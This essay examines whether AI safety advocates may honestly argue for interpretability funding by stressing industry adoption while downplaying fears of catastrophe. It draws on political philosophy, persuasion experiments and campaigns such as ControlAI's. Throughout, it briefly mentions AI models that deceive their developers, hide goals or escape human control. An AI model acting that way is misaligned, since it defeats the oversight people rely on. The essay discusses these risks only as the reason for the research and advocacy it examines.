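Suppose a safety advocate who worries mainly about catastrophe asks a senator's aide for interpretability funding. She lies if she tells him she has no such worry. She misleads him by omission if she says only true things about American industry and he therefore takes her for an industry lobbyist. She uses selective emphasis if she mentions both reasons but spends nine minutes on industry and one on catastrophe. The aide may then misjudge which reason matters more to her, but he knows enough to ask. The Federation of American Scientists memo is an example of selective emphasis because it puts scheming models at the end of a list.

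She might also argue from a premise that the aide believes and she doesn't, such as that the US must dominate AI. Whether this is dishonest depends largely on whether he knows she doesn't believe it.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading someone without lying can also be seriously wrong. In one of her examples, a man cooks dinner for a woman with a deadly peanut allergy, hoping to kill her. He uses peanut oil, so when she asks whether he put any peanuts in the food, he can truthfully say that he didn't. His careful wording does nothing to excuse him. If Saul is right, an advocate can't show that she behaved well just by showing that each of her sentences was true.

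### Rawls's rule for borrowed premises

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, called the open version of this practice "conjecture". The speaker reasons from what she takes to be another person's basic beliefs, and tries to show that those beliefs allow him to support democratic principles. For example, an atheist might suggest to a believer that religious toleration marks the limits God has set to human liberty. Rawls insisted that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker has to explain her intentions and make clear that she doesn't assert the premises herself.

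An advocate who followed this rule might tell the aide that she is mainly afraid of models that deceive people and doesn't mind which country leads in AI. She could add that anyone who wants America to lead has a reason to fund the same research.

Wong (2018), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, discusses a speech that Bernie Sanders, a secular Jew, gave at the evangelical Liberty University in 2015. Sanders quoted the Bible to argue that Christians should find extreme inequality intolerable, and told his audience that he was neither a theologian nor an expert on the Bible. Wong asks people who argue from their audience's beliefs to disclose what they themselves believe and to stay willing to change their minds, and admits that speakers who say they are outsiders may be less persuasive.

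Clayton and Stevens, the political philosophers whom Wong was criticising, reply that an honest speaker may still look dishonest. Listeners may suspect her of bias, resent an outsider explaining their own faith to them, or assume that she secretly thinks it silly. Clayton and Stevens would rather leave the argument to someone who shares the listeners' faith. By the same reasoning, an army engineer who wants dependable software could make the adoption argument while safety advocates concentrated on risk. This is honest if both mean what they say, but not if the engineer presents herself as independent after a safety organisation has recruited her and written her testimony.

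### Must the speaker believe the reason?

Micah J. Schwartzman, a philosopher of law, argues that sincerity is crucial to the integrity of politics and the courts. One reason is that critics can correct a decision only if they know the real reason for it. Suppose an agency's director funds interpretability because she fears deceptive models, but tells Congress that it will help American banks. If an economist proves that the banks don't need it, she will go on funding it anyway, and nobody will examine her fear of deceptive models, which might also be mistaken.

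Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity* distinguishes sincerity from candour, which is a more demanding duty. Candour may be desirable, but a judge who gives a justification she believes need not be completely open. By this standard, an advocate who believes the adoption argument may use it without mentioning catastrophe.

Rawls wrote that people exercise political power properly only when they sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer for it as officials are sufficient. An advocate might not meet this condition if she believes that interpretability will help companies but thinks they should pay for it themselves. If she would oppose the grant were she not afraid of catastrophe, she believes the adoption argument is true but not enough to justify the grant.

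The philosophers Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier think citizens don't need to share a reason for a law. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, they are convergence theorists, who consider a policy justified if each point of view provides good grounds for it. Consensus theorists want reasons that everyone can share or at least assess. Billingham's *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends Gaus and Vallier's position with the example of a guaranteed income for the long-term unemployed, which a libertarian, an egalitarian and a Christian might each support for reasons the other two reject. Rawls thought that winning over one group at a time in this way failed to provide a shared basis for law.

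Convergence seems to allow manipulation. Jonathan Quong, another philosopher, argues that if Alf thinks Betty's reason for supporting a law is false, he must think she has no good reason to support it, so he can't sincerely present the law as justified to her. Billingham answers with the case of Charles, who avoids pork because the Torah forbids it. Deborah rejects the Torah's authority, but she can see that Charles has a reason to avoid pork, given what he believes.

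Billingham treats plain errors of fact differently. Aristotle was justified in believing that the sun went round the Earth, but nobody with today's evidence would be. Alf manipulates Betty if he takes advantage of her reliance on information he knows to be false. So on the convergence view, an advocate may appeal to an official's wish for American leadership without sharing it, but she may not exploit his belief that interpretability can already guarantee how a weapon will behave, because she knows it can't.

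These philosophers were writing about coercive laws, not research grants, but the difference between appealing to someone's values and exploiting their mistakes matters just as much when they are deciding on a grant.

A listener may also have good reason to ask about motives when the argument is sound. Neblo, in *Motive Matters*, imagines someone who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people, although others oppose it for respectable reasons. A safety advocate's motive is far more creditable, but an official would want to know it because it helps him predict which projects she will lobby for once the money arrives.

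### Leahy and Alfour's accusation

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour attack tactful advocacy of this kind. They worked at an AI company called Conjecture, which has nothing to do with Rawls's term. Their subject was a halt to progress on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of mental work. Too many people, they wrote, had told them that a halt would be good but was infeasible, and that they would therefore be "tactical" in what they said while avoiding outright lies. Their argument against these people runs roughly as follows:

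1. Many people in AI safety believe that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would already have stopped, and that if it doesn't stop there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies.
2. They don't say this in public, and they support milder measures much more loudly.
3. Politicians and others therefore come to believe, wrongly, that most of the safety community thinks AI companies can acceptably carry on.
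4. Hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things is lying, whatever your intentions.
5. Nobody should lie in public about grave matters without a much better reason than gaining influence that they promise to use well.

Their main example was responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Safety advocates praised these policies, and people then told Leahy and Alfour that most of the safety community disagreed with them about a halt. They think the tactic is also bad strategy, because each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for others to speak.

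The claim about private beliefs is hard to check. At least one prominent target replied that he had never hidden his views. Others may have expected well-enforced safety standards to bring the risk below 10% without a general halt. If so, they had no such belief to hide. The third premise rests on the authors' conversations, though it's plausible that people judge what a community believes by what its members say most often.

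Premise 4 uses the word "lying" very broadly. A left-handed woman who doesn't mention it predictably leaves strangers believing that she is right-handed, but nobody calls her a liar. A commenter, Daniel, objected to Leahy and Alfour's essay with a political example. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Daniel saw nothing dishonest in this unless the campaigner is elsewhere dishonest about preferring $20.

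This reply defeats premise 4 as written, but it offers less help to someone who uses the adoption argument. The wage campaigner keeps quiet only about how large an increase she wants. Her reason for wanting $15 or $20 is the same, that low-paid workers should earn more, and legislators who vote for $15 know this. A closer parallel would be a campaigner who hopes a higher minimum wage will push companies to replace workers with machines, but tells legislators only that it will help the poor. She may sincerely believe it will do both. Many legislators would still feel deceived when they found out, because they would have voted differently or attached conditions.

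A narrower premise is that it is wrong to leave out a belief when the listener will predictably draw a false conclusion, the conclusion matters to his decision, and he is reasonably relying on the speaker to correct it. This premise would not imply that the left-handed woman or the $15 campaigner did anything wrong. A speaker who meets these conditions misleads the listener but does not lie. But if Saul is right that the difference seldom matters morally, Leahy and Alfour can stop calling the omission a lie and keep most of their case.

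They should also stop using the phrase "lying for personal gain". They apply it to anyone who misleads people to gain influence. That includes people who want the influence in order to prevent human extinction, which few would call personal gain.

### How much an advocate must volunteer

habryka and OliviaJ discussed the accusation in a published conversation, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. habryka helps to run the forum LessWrong, and OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year before moving to Washington. She thought that talk of lying and cowardice was off the mark, but agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make honesty more costly for others.

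Explaining how AI might take over the world takes a long time, and many steps of reasoning separate that danger from the policy OliviaJ is recommending. So she was often tempted to mention her main worry briefly and move on to something true that was easier to connect with the policy, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. She thought that advocates who do this mislead people about how worried they are.

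She also described a "missing mood". Officials often hear that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that they should balance innovation against safety. She wouldn't call this a lie, but it "doesn't sound like someone who thinks we all might die".

habryka sympathised with people who skip a long explanation, and objected more to active concealment. He had heard from several effective altruists in Washington that people there recruited others into important policy jobs, asked them to keep the strength of their connections quiet, and punished those who talked openly. He worried that such secrecy also hides any damage it does, and that officials who discovered it would become suspicious of everyone involved. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent effective altruist, had recently collapsed in a huge fraud. After that, he thought, the public had a very good reason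 to want to know who was connected to whom.

He allowed exceptions for people such as dissidents in the Soviet Union or gay people in a hostile society. He thought concealment was justified only if the speaker expected the listener to do something quite unreasonable with the truth. It wasn't enough for the speaker to have considered the listener's concerns and judged them wrong. OliviaJ was more lenient because she thought effective altruists faced some undeserved stigma. She would let people not mention their affiliations as long as they answered honestly if asked and didn't ask others to play them down.

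Both doubted that Leahy and Alfour had met their own standard. habryka recalled Alfour pressing LessWrong to delete criticism of OpenAI on the grounds that it made diplomacy harder. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture. If habryka is right, Leahy and Alfour have been inconsistent, but their standard may still be good.

### Four advocates

Anna, Ben, Carla and David all fear catastrophe, and all want Congress to fund interpretability.

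Anna believes and states both the adoption argument and the risk argument. She does nothing wrong under any of these views, even if she puts adoption first. OliviaJ might ask whether she mentions catastrophe in the same tone she would use for a rounding error in a spreadsheet. Leahy and Alfour would ask whether she also wants AI progress to stop and hasn't said so.

Ben also believes both arguments but gives only the one about adoption. Leahy and Alfour would call him a liar if his listeners predictably conclude that he isn't worried. He satisfies Schwartzman's principle of sincerity because he believes the reason he gives, although he falls short of candour. Convergence theorists wouldn't fault him either, provided the official has a good reason of her own. Under Rawls's test, he must also think that adoption alone would justify the grant.

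It may be best to judge Ben by what he is asking for. If he wants a prize for tools that halve a chatbot's error rate, the official will get what she thinks she is paying for, and his fears hardly affect her. But if he wants a programme with wording that leaves the choice of projects open, and plans to steer it towards research on deceptive models, he is concealing something about the programme itself, and she would have good reason to feel misled.

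Carla doubts the adoption argument but uses it because officials like it. Schwartzman would condemn her, and so would Rawls unless she admits that she is arguing from premises she doesn't hold. On the convergence view, she may appeal to an official's desire for national dominance even if she dislikes that goal, but if she doubts that interpretability will speed up adoption, she may not exploit what she takes to be the official's factual mistake. Most of the serious doubts about the adoption argument are factual, such as whether opacity keeps buyers away, so few people in her position could defend themselves on the convergence view. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that interpretability will persuade banks to adopt AI, she can honestly tell officials that it might, but not that it will.

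When an official asks David whether he worries about catastrophe, he says no. This is a lie by any definition, and none of these writers defends it. Even habryka's exception for people who face persecution wouldn't cover him, since the worst he can expect is that the official stops talking to him.

Evasive answers are harder to judge. habryka cites a Senate hearing at which a senator asked Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might arise. Matheny said he didn't know, which habryka thought came close to deception. But Matheny went on to recommend outside testing and controls on the supply of computing power, and people can worry about a danger without knowing how likely it is or when it might come. A witness in that position could say that he doesn't know how likely a catastrophe is, but that it worries him a great deal.

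### Company chiefs, think tanks and civil servants

The head of an AI company has the strongest duty to speak about catastrophe, because he may know things about his models that outsiders can't find out. If the head of a car company promotes brake research as good for exports while privately doubting the brakes on cars already on the road, he is withholding a warning. Amodei, who puts risk before adoption, can't fairly be accused of this. Leahy and Alfour claim that many heads of AI companies privately say progress should stop, but won't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race. If so, their silence does more harm than anything a think tank leaves out of a memo. Leahy and Alfour also expect more of leaders, funders and early employees because other people copy them.

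A think tank rarely has secret knowledge of this kind, and Rawls's duty of public reason doesn't apply to it. He applied that duty to judges, officials and candidates for office, and left civil society groups free to argue as they liked. But an aide may trust a think tank's memo more than a company's because he reads the first as research and the second as lobbying. If a foundation funded the memo because it fears catastrophe, the aide needs to know that aim as well as the foundation's name, since the name alone may mean nothing to him.

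A civil servant owes the most openness to the people she works for. If she advises a minister on interpretability but doesn't mention her fear that models may deceive their developers, she is deciding for him what he may consider, even though he is the one voters can remove. She has more freedom in public. When she drafts a speech about competitiveness for the minister, the reasons in it are his, so he is the one who has to believe them.

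Ben could repair most of his omission with one sentence saying that his organisation works on interpretability mainly because it fears a catastrophe, that its funders share this fear, and that the memo is about a further benefit he also believes in. The official has to see this before she decides, so a line on the organisation's website isn't enough. Carla would have to say that she doesn't believe the premise of her argument, because disclosing her motives wouldn't excuse a factual claim she thinks is false. David would have to correct his answer.

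The wording of the disclosure also matters, as OliviaJ's complaint about the missing mood suggests. An advocate who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in three, but discloses only "an interest in long-term safety", has told the official almost nothing about how worried they are.

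## How audiences respond to indirect and direct arguments

Ben could answer most of his critics with his one sentence about catastrophe, but he may fear that he would lose the grant by including it. He could also lose the grant by leaving it out, because officials meet lobbyists all the time and form their own ideas about what each one wants. They may notice if the reason he gives doesn't fit what else they know about him.

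### How a listener spots a poor fit

Officials can judge an advocate's motives by comparing the stated reason with the views they already associate with the advocate and with what the advocate is asking for. If an organisation famous for warning about extinction argues for a research programme on the grounds that it would help American banks, officials may decide that the banks are a pretext. They will then give less weight to its claims about banks, and they will be warier of the programme because they no longer know what it is for.

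The request can give an advocate away even if the official knows nothing else about them. Suppose an official starts out 80% confident that an organisation cares mainly about adoption. The organisation then asks for most of the money to go on searching models for hidden goals. If 5% of organisations that cared mainly about adoption would ask for this, and 50% of those that cared mainly about catastrophe would, the official's odds in favour of adoption fall from 4 to 1 to

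4 × (5% ÷ 50%) = 0.4 to 1,

or a probability of about 29%. The figures are invented, but the official could reach a conclusion like this without looking anything up.

A request can also be too small for the reason given for it. Someone who warns that everyone may die and then asks for a little paperwork sounds as if they don't believe the warning.

Terwel, Harinck and colleagues tested what happens when an organisation gives a reason people don't expect from it (*Just say what they expect you to say*, 2009). They told 78 students at Leiden University that either environmental groups or industrial firms had written a report in favour of carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at power plants and buries it. Each student then read one argument from the report, either that the technology would reduce acid pollution or that it would help Dutch exports. A separate group of students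 had found the two arguments about equally credible.

The students expected environmental groups to care about the environment and firms to care about money. They rated the environmental groups' honesty at 4.64 on a seven-point scale when the groups made the environmental argument, but at 3.75 when they made the economic one. Trust in the groups also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. This small experiment is the closest to the adoption argument, because it tests a group with a public-spirited cause that appeals to national prosperity.

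In a follow-up study in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, Terwel (2009) gave 51 students a report by industrial firms. Average trust in the firms was 2.84 among students who read two environmental arguments, 3.84 among those who read two economic arguments, and 4.10 among those who read one of each. Giving an unexpected environmental reason therefore didn't reduce trust when the firms also gave an expected economic one. An advocate could take this as support for leading with adoption and also stating the risk, though Terwel didn't test the mixed message with environmental groups.

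Another of his experiments suggests that a reputation for dishonesty can damage the cause as well as the speaker. When people thought an organisation lacked integrity, they liked carbon capture less if the organisation supported it than if the organisation opposed it.

These effects depend on the listener already having some expectation. A congressional aide who has never heard of an organisation cannot compare its argument with its reputation. A pitch based only on adoption may work well on that aide until they read more about AI.

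### The business case for diversity

Companies that want a more diverse workforce can similarly argue that diversity improves performance (the business case) or that it is the right thing to do (the fairness case). Georgeac and Rattan (2022), in *The business case for diversity backfires*, used software to classify the public statements of Fortune 500 companies. About 80% made the business case and fewer than 5% made the fairness case, according to the American Psychological Association's summary, *Diversity messages may backfire when companies focus on diversity's benefits* (2022).

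Georgeac and Rattan then ran five experiments in which job seekers read a statement from a fictional company and said how much they expected to belong there and wanted to join. The participants were 151 LGBTQ+ professionals, two samples of 371 and 509 people seeking jobs in science and engineering, 480 African American students, and a final sample of 1,019 that also included white Americans. The LGBTQ+ professionals, the women in science and engineering and the African American students all expected to belong less after reading the business case than the fairness case, and so were less interested in joining. Men in science and engineering responded the same way to both.

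The fairness case also did some harm, about half as much as the business case. In an interview with Time, Georgeac said that a company might do best to state its commitment without justifying it. She also described a related experiment in which women read one of the two cases just before a practice interview for a consulting job. The interviewers, who didn't know what each woman had read, gave lower ratings to those who had read the business case.

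This result may not apply to advocates' arguments. The participants worried that an employer who valued their group's contribution to the business would judge their work through stereotypes about that group. They could worry about this without suspecting the company of hiding its motives. An official who hears the adoption argument has no such worry, and is more like a manager the company hopes to persuade than a job seeker it puts off.

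The analogy works better for the people an interpretability programme needs to hire. A young researcher who wants to catch deceptive models may read that the programme exists to help American firms compete, and conclude that it has no place for her. If enough people like her stay away, the programme will drift faster towards product debugging. Nobody has tested this, but it is the closest parallel to what Georgeac and Rattan found.

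In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) studied a situation closer to lobbying, in which employees try to get management to act on social issues. Earlier research had found that employees believe economic language works best on managers, but this study found that moral language was more influential. In a summary from Michigan Ross, his business school, Mayer added that moral language can be more effective when employees fit the issue to the company's values and mission, because managers then feel guilty in advance about doing nothing.

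A defence agency already has a mission to protect people from catastrophe, so an advocate might fit the risk argument to that mission without mentioning market share. However, the issues Mayer studied included poverty and the environment, which managers already knew to be real. Guilt is unlikely to move an official who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary.

### Soares's case for plain speech

Some safety advocates think the danger of AI sounds imaginary partly because of how their colleagues talk about it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) argues that people pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so if an advocate mentions extinction as though it were shameful to believe in, listeners will treat it that way too. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI since long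 before ChatGPT.

He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they already had much bigger worries, including the one the guests had avoided raising, that superintelligence might wipe people out in a process that could start within three years.

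Most of his other evidence comes from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is a better response than most people would have predicted for a book with that title, but the sample is small. Soares also reports less encouraging results. Most elected officials declined to comment, and those in Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. He was also asking his readers to preorder the book, so he had a reason to sound hopeful.

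His test for advocates is whether they have "straightforwardly named the key issue" and said how dire they think it is. They don't have to be as frightening as possible. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger fails the test by saying only that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, as OliviaJ was tempted to do in Washington. Someone who thinks the danger is quite likely also fails by calling it unlikely but worth attention because the stakes are so high.

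Whether an argument passes the test depends on what the speaker believes. The Federation of American Scientists memo passes if its author thinks scheming models are one weakness among many, but not if the author thinks they are the main reason to act. In a related comment, a reader who disagreed with Soares about a great deal said that an advocate who doesn't believe everyone will die can still say, with equal confidence, that the risk is real and that society is doing too little about it.

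Another commenter accepted that advocates should state their concerns plainly, but thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't. Listeners may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid, and keep their real objections to themselves. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe, and said he wasn't asking anyone to pretend.

He also supports alliances, in which an advocate would tell a senator their own beliefs, add that the senator needn't agree, offer to explain the reasons whenever the senator is interested, and suggest that until then they "work together in areas where our interests overlap". On this view, an advocate may use the adoption argument with a senator who wants American leadership, provided the senator has already heard about the danger. Rawls asked for something similar from speakers who argue from someone else's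 premises.

### Two readings of SB 1047

Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He says it more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. While supporters were drafting the bill, he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to give it real force. They didn't take this advice, and the legislature weakened the bill further before passing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

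One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, took the veto as proof that his advice had been wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder version might have become law.

Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz had said regulation would put the US behind China, and J. D. Vance had said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares thinks politicians who talked like this saw the bill as ordinary interference in a growing industry and had not understood that it was about extinction. He also thinks the bill invited this reading, because it was "practically … fishy" for its supporters to ask for annual reports if they believed that everyone might die.

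Each of them could explain the bill's failure with what they already believed, so the failure can't show which of them was right. Finding out would require knowing how a milder bill and a blunter one would have fared, but California voted on neither. Soares concedes this.

His quotations don't help much either. Cruz and Vance were federal politicians with no vote in California, and they were talking about regulation in general. Newsom, who made the decision, complained in his veto message that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He may have had other reasons he didn't give, but this complaint is about which models to regulate, so it isn't evidence for stating the bill's safety aims more or less openly.

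A drafter of SB 1047 said the endorsements for Soares's book were "slightly breaking" their model of what politicians would accept. But the drafter still wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder, because an argument that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to stop companies building superintelligence, has tried the direct approach on a much larger scale. It began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no political connections. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its policy adviser, García Martínez, recalls being told that no lawmaker would ever support a statement with such strong wording. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 lawmakers, and one in three had supported the statement.

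The later figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. About three full-time staff held more than 160 meetings, and by 5 May 2026, after sixteen months, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support ControlAI when they met it went on to sign. At that rate, 160 meetings with one politician each would yield about 78 signatures, so many of the rest must have come about differently, for example through emails or meetings with several politicians at once.

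A conversion rate near one half is impressive, since García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. But the rate excludes everyone who ignored ControlAI's emails, and the signatories make up about 9% of the UK's parliamentarians.

The statement is also less blunt than ControlAI's reputation would suggest. It begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company chiefs have called for reducing the risk of extinction. It then says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, while superintelligence would endanger security. Signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. They are endorsing growth as well as caution, a combination that resembles the mixed message in Terwel's follow-up.

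García Martínez shows lawmakers a list of famous people who have said that AI could cause extinction, because lawmakers then want to know why those people are worried. If she made the claim herself, she would have to prove it, and lawmakers have no particular reason to trust a policy adviser from a small charity. Engagious had less success with famous names among American conservatives. British lawmakers may be more deferential, or García Martínez may have done better because she had 45 minutes to answer questions.

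#### The comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Some of these measured quite different things. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge attracted 1,152 local councillors in two months, Greenpeace collected promises from voters, and Results UK counted membership of parliamentary groups over forty years. The Conservative Environment Network and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group organised mainly within one party.

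The remaining three sought support from individual MPs for a specific aim. Zero Hour wanted a law on climate and nature, the People's Pledge a referendum on membership of the European Union, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask a binding climate law. The assessment's figures give the following rates:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month | Lawmakers of all kinds per parliamentary staff member per year |
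|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 66 | 2.9 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 6–12 |

The assessment puts ControlAI at or near the top for speed of recruitment, which is fair if peers and members of the devolved legislatures count equally with MPs. If only MPs count, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. It did better relative to the size of its staff, though Zero Hour may have matched it on that measure with the help of volunteers and about 75,000 registered supporters.

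ControlAI also had a harder subject than the People's Pledge or Zero Hour. A YouGov poll had found 61% support for a referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour launched. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. However, the assessment covers well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so it doesn't show how often an unknown group with a strange message fails.

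Its authors disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found and which works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. ControlAI also supplied most of the underlying numbers. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Outsiders can at least check the signatures, which are public. AE Studio could not offer comparable evidence for its conversations with Republicans.

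#### From signatures to law

None of this had changed the law by May 2026. ControlAI's supporters had secured two debates in the House of Lords, and a cross-party group of MPs had proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment. By contrast, Friends of the Earth won the Climate Change Act three and a half years after it launched the Big Ask.

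British governments usually control what Parliament passes, and ControlAI had little access to ministers. The assessment found records of at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI. Lawmakers who sign a statement may also be unwilling to vote against their party. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, replies that governments won't make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence unless the people in them are convinced of the danger. If he is right, the signatures are a necessary first step, but they don't show that the later steps will happen.

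No one has given similar lawmakers an adoption-only pitch and compared the results. It might have won over 60% of them, or 20%. ControlAI has shown that an advocate can mention extinction to a politician and still win their support, which many in the field had doubted. Its American work is more recent and harder to judge. With about one full-time staff member, it briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices within nine months, but the assessment doesn't include how many of them agreed to anything.

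### When the warning looks like a tactic

Advocates who state their safety concerns openly can arouse as much suspicion as those who keep quiet about them. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of AI systems that nobody fully understands. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that suit a large company and burden its smaller rivals. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

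A week later Amodei published a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American leadership in AI, in which he mentioned the company's defence work and its praise for the AI Action Plan. He answered a charge about the company's motives with something close to the adoption argument. That may have been a sensible way to reassure the White House, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who already thought Anthropic chose its reasons to suit its audience.

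Terwel's experiments help explain the accusation. People expect a company to care about money, so they may think a public-spirited warning from one hides a commercial motive. In his follow-up, students rated the honesty of industrial firms at 2.92 when the firms gave only environmental arguments and 4.29 when they gave only economic ones. A speaker looks evasive when its argument doesn't match the motive people expect, whether it is a safety charity talking about exports or an AI company talking about extinction. An AI company would do better to admit its commercial interest alongside the warning, as Amodei did when he wrote that Anthropic hoped to profit from interpretability.

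The parallel isn't exact, since Sacks was a venture capitalist who opposed most regulation of AI and might have attacked Anthropic whatever Clark had written. But García Martínez met a milder version of the same suspicion among British lawmakers, some of whom thought technology chiefs were exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. She calls this a fair concern, but points to people who lost money by speaking out, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to do so, and employees who were willing to give up shares worth millions. A non-profit can make this reply more easily than a company, because it has nothing to sell.

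### What changed in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, his post on X drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

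The number of views a post gets is a poor measure of what people believe, and Axios didn't survey officials. Still, an advocate who mentions extinction to a congressional aide is now much less likely to be the first to do so. Two years earlier, they might have spent most of the meeting explaining why anyone would think such a thing. It is easier to be candid now that they can begin with something the aide has probably seen in the news.

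In other ways, arguing directly about the danger has become harder. Many people read Hubinger's post as a blunder or as "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Advocates with no connection to the company may have to explain that they aren't helping to advertise it. Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed a ban on superintelligence, and some Republicans may come to see concern about the danger as a left-wing cause. An advocate who wants their support would have to address that association as well as make the argument.

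The effect on an adoption-only pitch is easier to predict. In 2024 most aides had no idea what people in AI safety believed, so an organisation could talk about reliability without seeming to leave anything out. After Coxon's resignation, more of them will associate AI safety with extinction. Those aides will be like Terwel's students, who knew what to expect from an environmental group and rated it lower when it talked about exports.

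An advocate can work out roughly how much this matters. Suppose that out of 100 congressional offices, 50 would support interpretability funding after an adoption-only pitch and 40 after a candid one. Some of the 50 will later learn the advocate's real concern, and some of those will feel misled and withdraw. The adoption-only pitch keeps

50 × (1 − share that learn × share of those that withdraw)

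offices. If half of the offices that learn the truth withdraw, it beats the candid pitch only while fewer than 40% of them learn it. With one office in ten finding out, which might have been a reasonable guess in 2024, the adoption-only pitch keeps 47 or 48 offices. With half of them finding out, it keeps 37 or 38 and does worse than candour.

Support for the candid pitch may not stay at 40 either. If the publicity has raised it to 45, the adoption-only pitch loses its advantage once 20% of its supporters find out. If talk of hype and party politics has lowered it to 35, the adoption-only pitch keeps its advantage until 60% find out. These numbers are also invented, and the answer probably differs between offices. The calculation also leaves out what happens when an office that feels misled tells others.

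The change poses little risk to some speakers. An army engineer who wants dependable software can still make the adoption argument and be believed, because people expect it from an army engineer. An organisation with "AI safety" in its name can't count on being believed. Officials who have read about Coxon may ask its staff whether they think AI could kill everyone, and anyone who had planned not to mention that concern will have to either disclose it or tell David's lie.

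## What later safety rules need as a justification

An advocate who wins a research grant by talking about reliability may come back a few years later with a harder request. Suppose researchers by then have a tool that finds hidden goals in a model fairly well, and the advocate wants a law requiring every leading developer to use it before release. The grant cost taxpayers a little and cost AI companies nothing. The law would cost companies money and delay products that people want, so legislators will ask for a stronger reason. Critics of the adoption argument doubt that it can provide one:

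1. Governments usually justify a binding rule on a business by pointing to harm that the business would otherwise do to other people.
2. The adoption argument describes benefits to the companies that sell AI and the customers who buy it.
3. Buyers and sellers can pursue those benefits without a law.
4. So officials who have heard only the adoption argument have little reason to impose a rule that slows adoption, and some reason to oppose it.

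### Who bears the cost of a disaster

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Factory smoke is the usual example, because neighbours breathe it whether or not they buy the factory's products. A deceptive model could also harm people who have never used AI, and on a much larger scale.

Some invented numbers show why a sensible company would neglect this. Suppose it is considering two projects that cost $10 million each. The first reduces everyday errors and saves its customers $30 million, much of which the company can recover by charging more. It will do this without a law. The second is a deep audit for hidden goals, which lowers the chance that the model causes a $100 billion disaster from 0.10% to 0.05%. The company and its customers would bear $2 billion of the loss, and everyone else $98 billion. The expected benefit of the audit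 is

to the company and its customers: 0.05% × $2 billion = $1 million

to everyone else: 0.05% × $98 billion = $49 million.

The audit costs $10 million and is worth five times that, but a company that counts only the first line won't buy it, because it would save only $1 million. The company may spend far too little on everyone else even if it spends the right amount on its customers.

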